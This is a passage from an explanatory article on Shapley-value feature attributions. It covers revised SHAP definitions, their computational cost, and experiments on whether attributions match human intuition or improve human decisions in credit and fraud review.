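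The user also has to decide which outputs count as the same prediction. If the bank approves everyone who scores at least 40 and wants to explain only the approval, a high income alone guarantees approval. Income then gets an attribution of 1 and the job gets 0.

An example in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* shows how sensitive the scores can be to this decision. A small regression tree outputs 1 whenever x₁ is 1, 1.5 for (0, 1) and −0.5 for (0, 0), and the explicand is again (1, 1). The paper treats outputs as the same if they differ by at most 0.5, but inconsistently lists 1.5 as different from 1. With a threshold just below 0.5, the scores are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, which is the paper's intended result. At exactly 0.5, either feature alone guarantees the prediction, so each gets ½.

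A guarantee must also hold for every combination of values, including those that never occur. Among the bank's actual applicants, an expensive postcode and a steady job always go with a score of 60, but the postcode still counts as irrelevant because the definition includes high earners in cheap districts and low earners in expensive ones. Critics of RBShap object to its use of impossible inputs, and the same objection applies to the revised scores.

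The revised scores can also be harder to compute. For some kinds of logical circuits, fast algorithms exist for ordinary Shapley values, but computing the revised scores is NP-hard, which means no fast general method is known. Létoffé and colleagues propose an alternative called sSHAP that takes less computation. It runs the ordinary SHAP package on a new model that outputs 1 if the original model's prediction matches its prediction for the explicand, and 0 otherwise.

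They compared the two on six small decision trees with 112 inputs in total. SHAP gave an irrelevant feature more credit than a relevant one for 43 inputs, and sSHAP did so for none. The trees came from an earlier paper that used them to criticise SHAP, so the 43 failures don't indicate how often this problem occurs with trained models. sSHAP isn't guaranteed to avoid the problem on other models, because it explains a yes-or-no classifier, and the four-feature example above shows that the problem can occur with such classifiers too.

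### Do attributions match human intuition?

Mathematical arguments can show which conclusions are valid, but finding out what people do with attributions requires experiments. In a small experiment in their 2017 paper, Lundberg and Lee asked people to assign credit in simple made-up cases and compared the most common answers with the output of several methods. In one case, a sickness score was 2 for a patient with both a fever and a cough, 5 for a patient with only one of them, and 0 for a patient with neither. In another, three men shared a $5 prize that depended on the best of their individual results, which were 5, 4 and 0.

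The Shapley values are 1 for each symptom and $3, $2 and $0 for the three men. Lundberg and Lee reported that people's answers agreed more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, and presented this as evidence for their method.

The sickness score also shows why such agreement is weak evidence that attributions are useful. Curing either symptom would raise the score from 2 to 5, but each symptom's attribution of +1 suggests that curing it would lower the score. People may find an equal split natural and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. A more useful experiment measures whether people make better decisions with an explanation than without one.

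### Decisions with and without attributions

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, whose deletion tests compared zero and mean baselines, also ran an experiment of this kind. Their 37 participants reviewed cases from five datasets, covering maternal health, two kinds of consumer credit, income and real card payments. For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and the data on the person or payment, then judged whether the case was a risk and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong.

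In most reviews, participants also saw a bar chart of the four largest attributions, with short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". In the control condition, they saw no explanation. The attributions came from one of eight definitions, assigned at random, and participants didn't know which. They also rated each explanation as clear or confusing.

The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome between two conditions, so a value of 1 means no difference. The ratios for accuracy and confidence compare each explanation with no explanation, while those for clarity compare it with the average explanation, because people who see no explanation have nothing to rate.

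| How absent features are filled in | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Mean baseline | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Whole rows (RBShap) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Each feature separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Matching rows (CES) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| All values equally likely | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Altered inputs with a different outcome | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
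| Rows with outputs in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

None of the eight definitions reliably improved accuracy, but several made people more confident, especially CES, the mean baseline and the altered inputs. If participants had a 50% chance of reporting at least a certain level of confidence without an explanation, CES would raise that chance to about 61%.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The concern is reasonable, since people who become more confident without becoming more accurate see less reason to question a wrong score. But higher confidence doesn't necessarily mean that people rely more on the model. A direct test would measure whether explanations made participants more likely to agree with the model when it was wrong.

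The accuracy results are also imprecise. The odds ratio for CES has a standard error of 0.19, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.68 to 1.44. If people were right 80% of the time without an explanation, this interval would correspond to accuracy between 73% and 85% with one. The study therefore gives no evidence that attributions help, but it can't rule out a modest benefit or harm.

Accuracy depended much more on the quality of the model's score. People did far worse on cases where the score was further from the truth (the odds ratio for the size of the model's error was 0.19). Neither the attributions nor the raw data seem to have helped them much when the score was bad.

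Developers who choose a definition by automated tests may pick one that people find confusing. The zero baseline had the best result on the deletion test, but participants rated it the most confusing, and it made a typical review about 16% longer. Explanations that concentrated the credit on a few features were associated with lower confidence, although designers often assume they are easier to understand.

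The last definition in the table is close to what Merrick and Taly recommend for a contrastive question, because it compares a case only with rows whose outputs fall in a chosen range. Participants found it confusing too, but their confusion may come more from the presentation than from the definition. They didn't know which definition they were seeing, and a comparison with low-risk cases is hard to interpret without knowing that those are the cases being used.

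The explanations were also approximations, because Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the attributions to save time. For CES, the network's top feature matched that of a much longer KernelSHAP calculation only 63% of the time, compared with 90% for the zero baseline. The rise in confidence under CES therefore came from explanations that often put the wrong feature first, and more accurate explanations might have had a different effect.

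Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, too few to show how professionals in general respond. Many of the others knew machine learning and Shapley values well, unlike most loan officers or applicants. The experiment also couldn't measure whether people learn to use attributions better over months of work.

Five of the seven authors list Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, as an employer. The finding that explanations didn't improve decisions doesn't obviously benefit the company, but it comes from one interface and one set of tasks. One of the datasets is proprietary, so outsiders can't fully repeat the experiment, although the team released the record of all 3,735 reviews. A lender that plans to show attributions to its staff could run the same comparison on its own cases, with some reviewers seeing only the score and the data.
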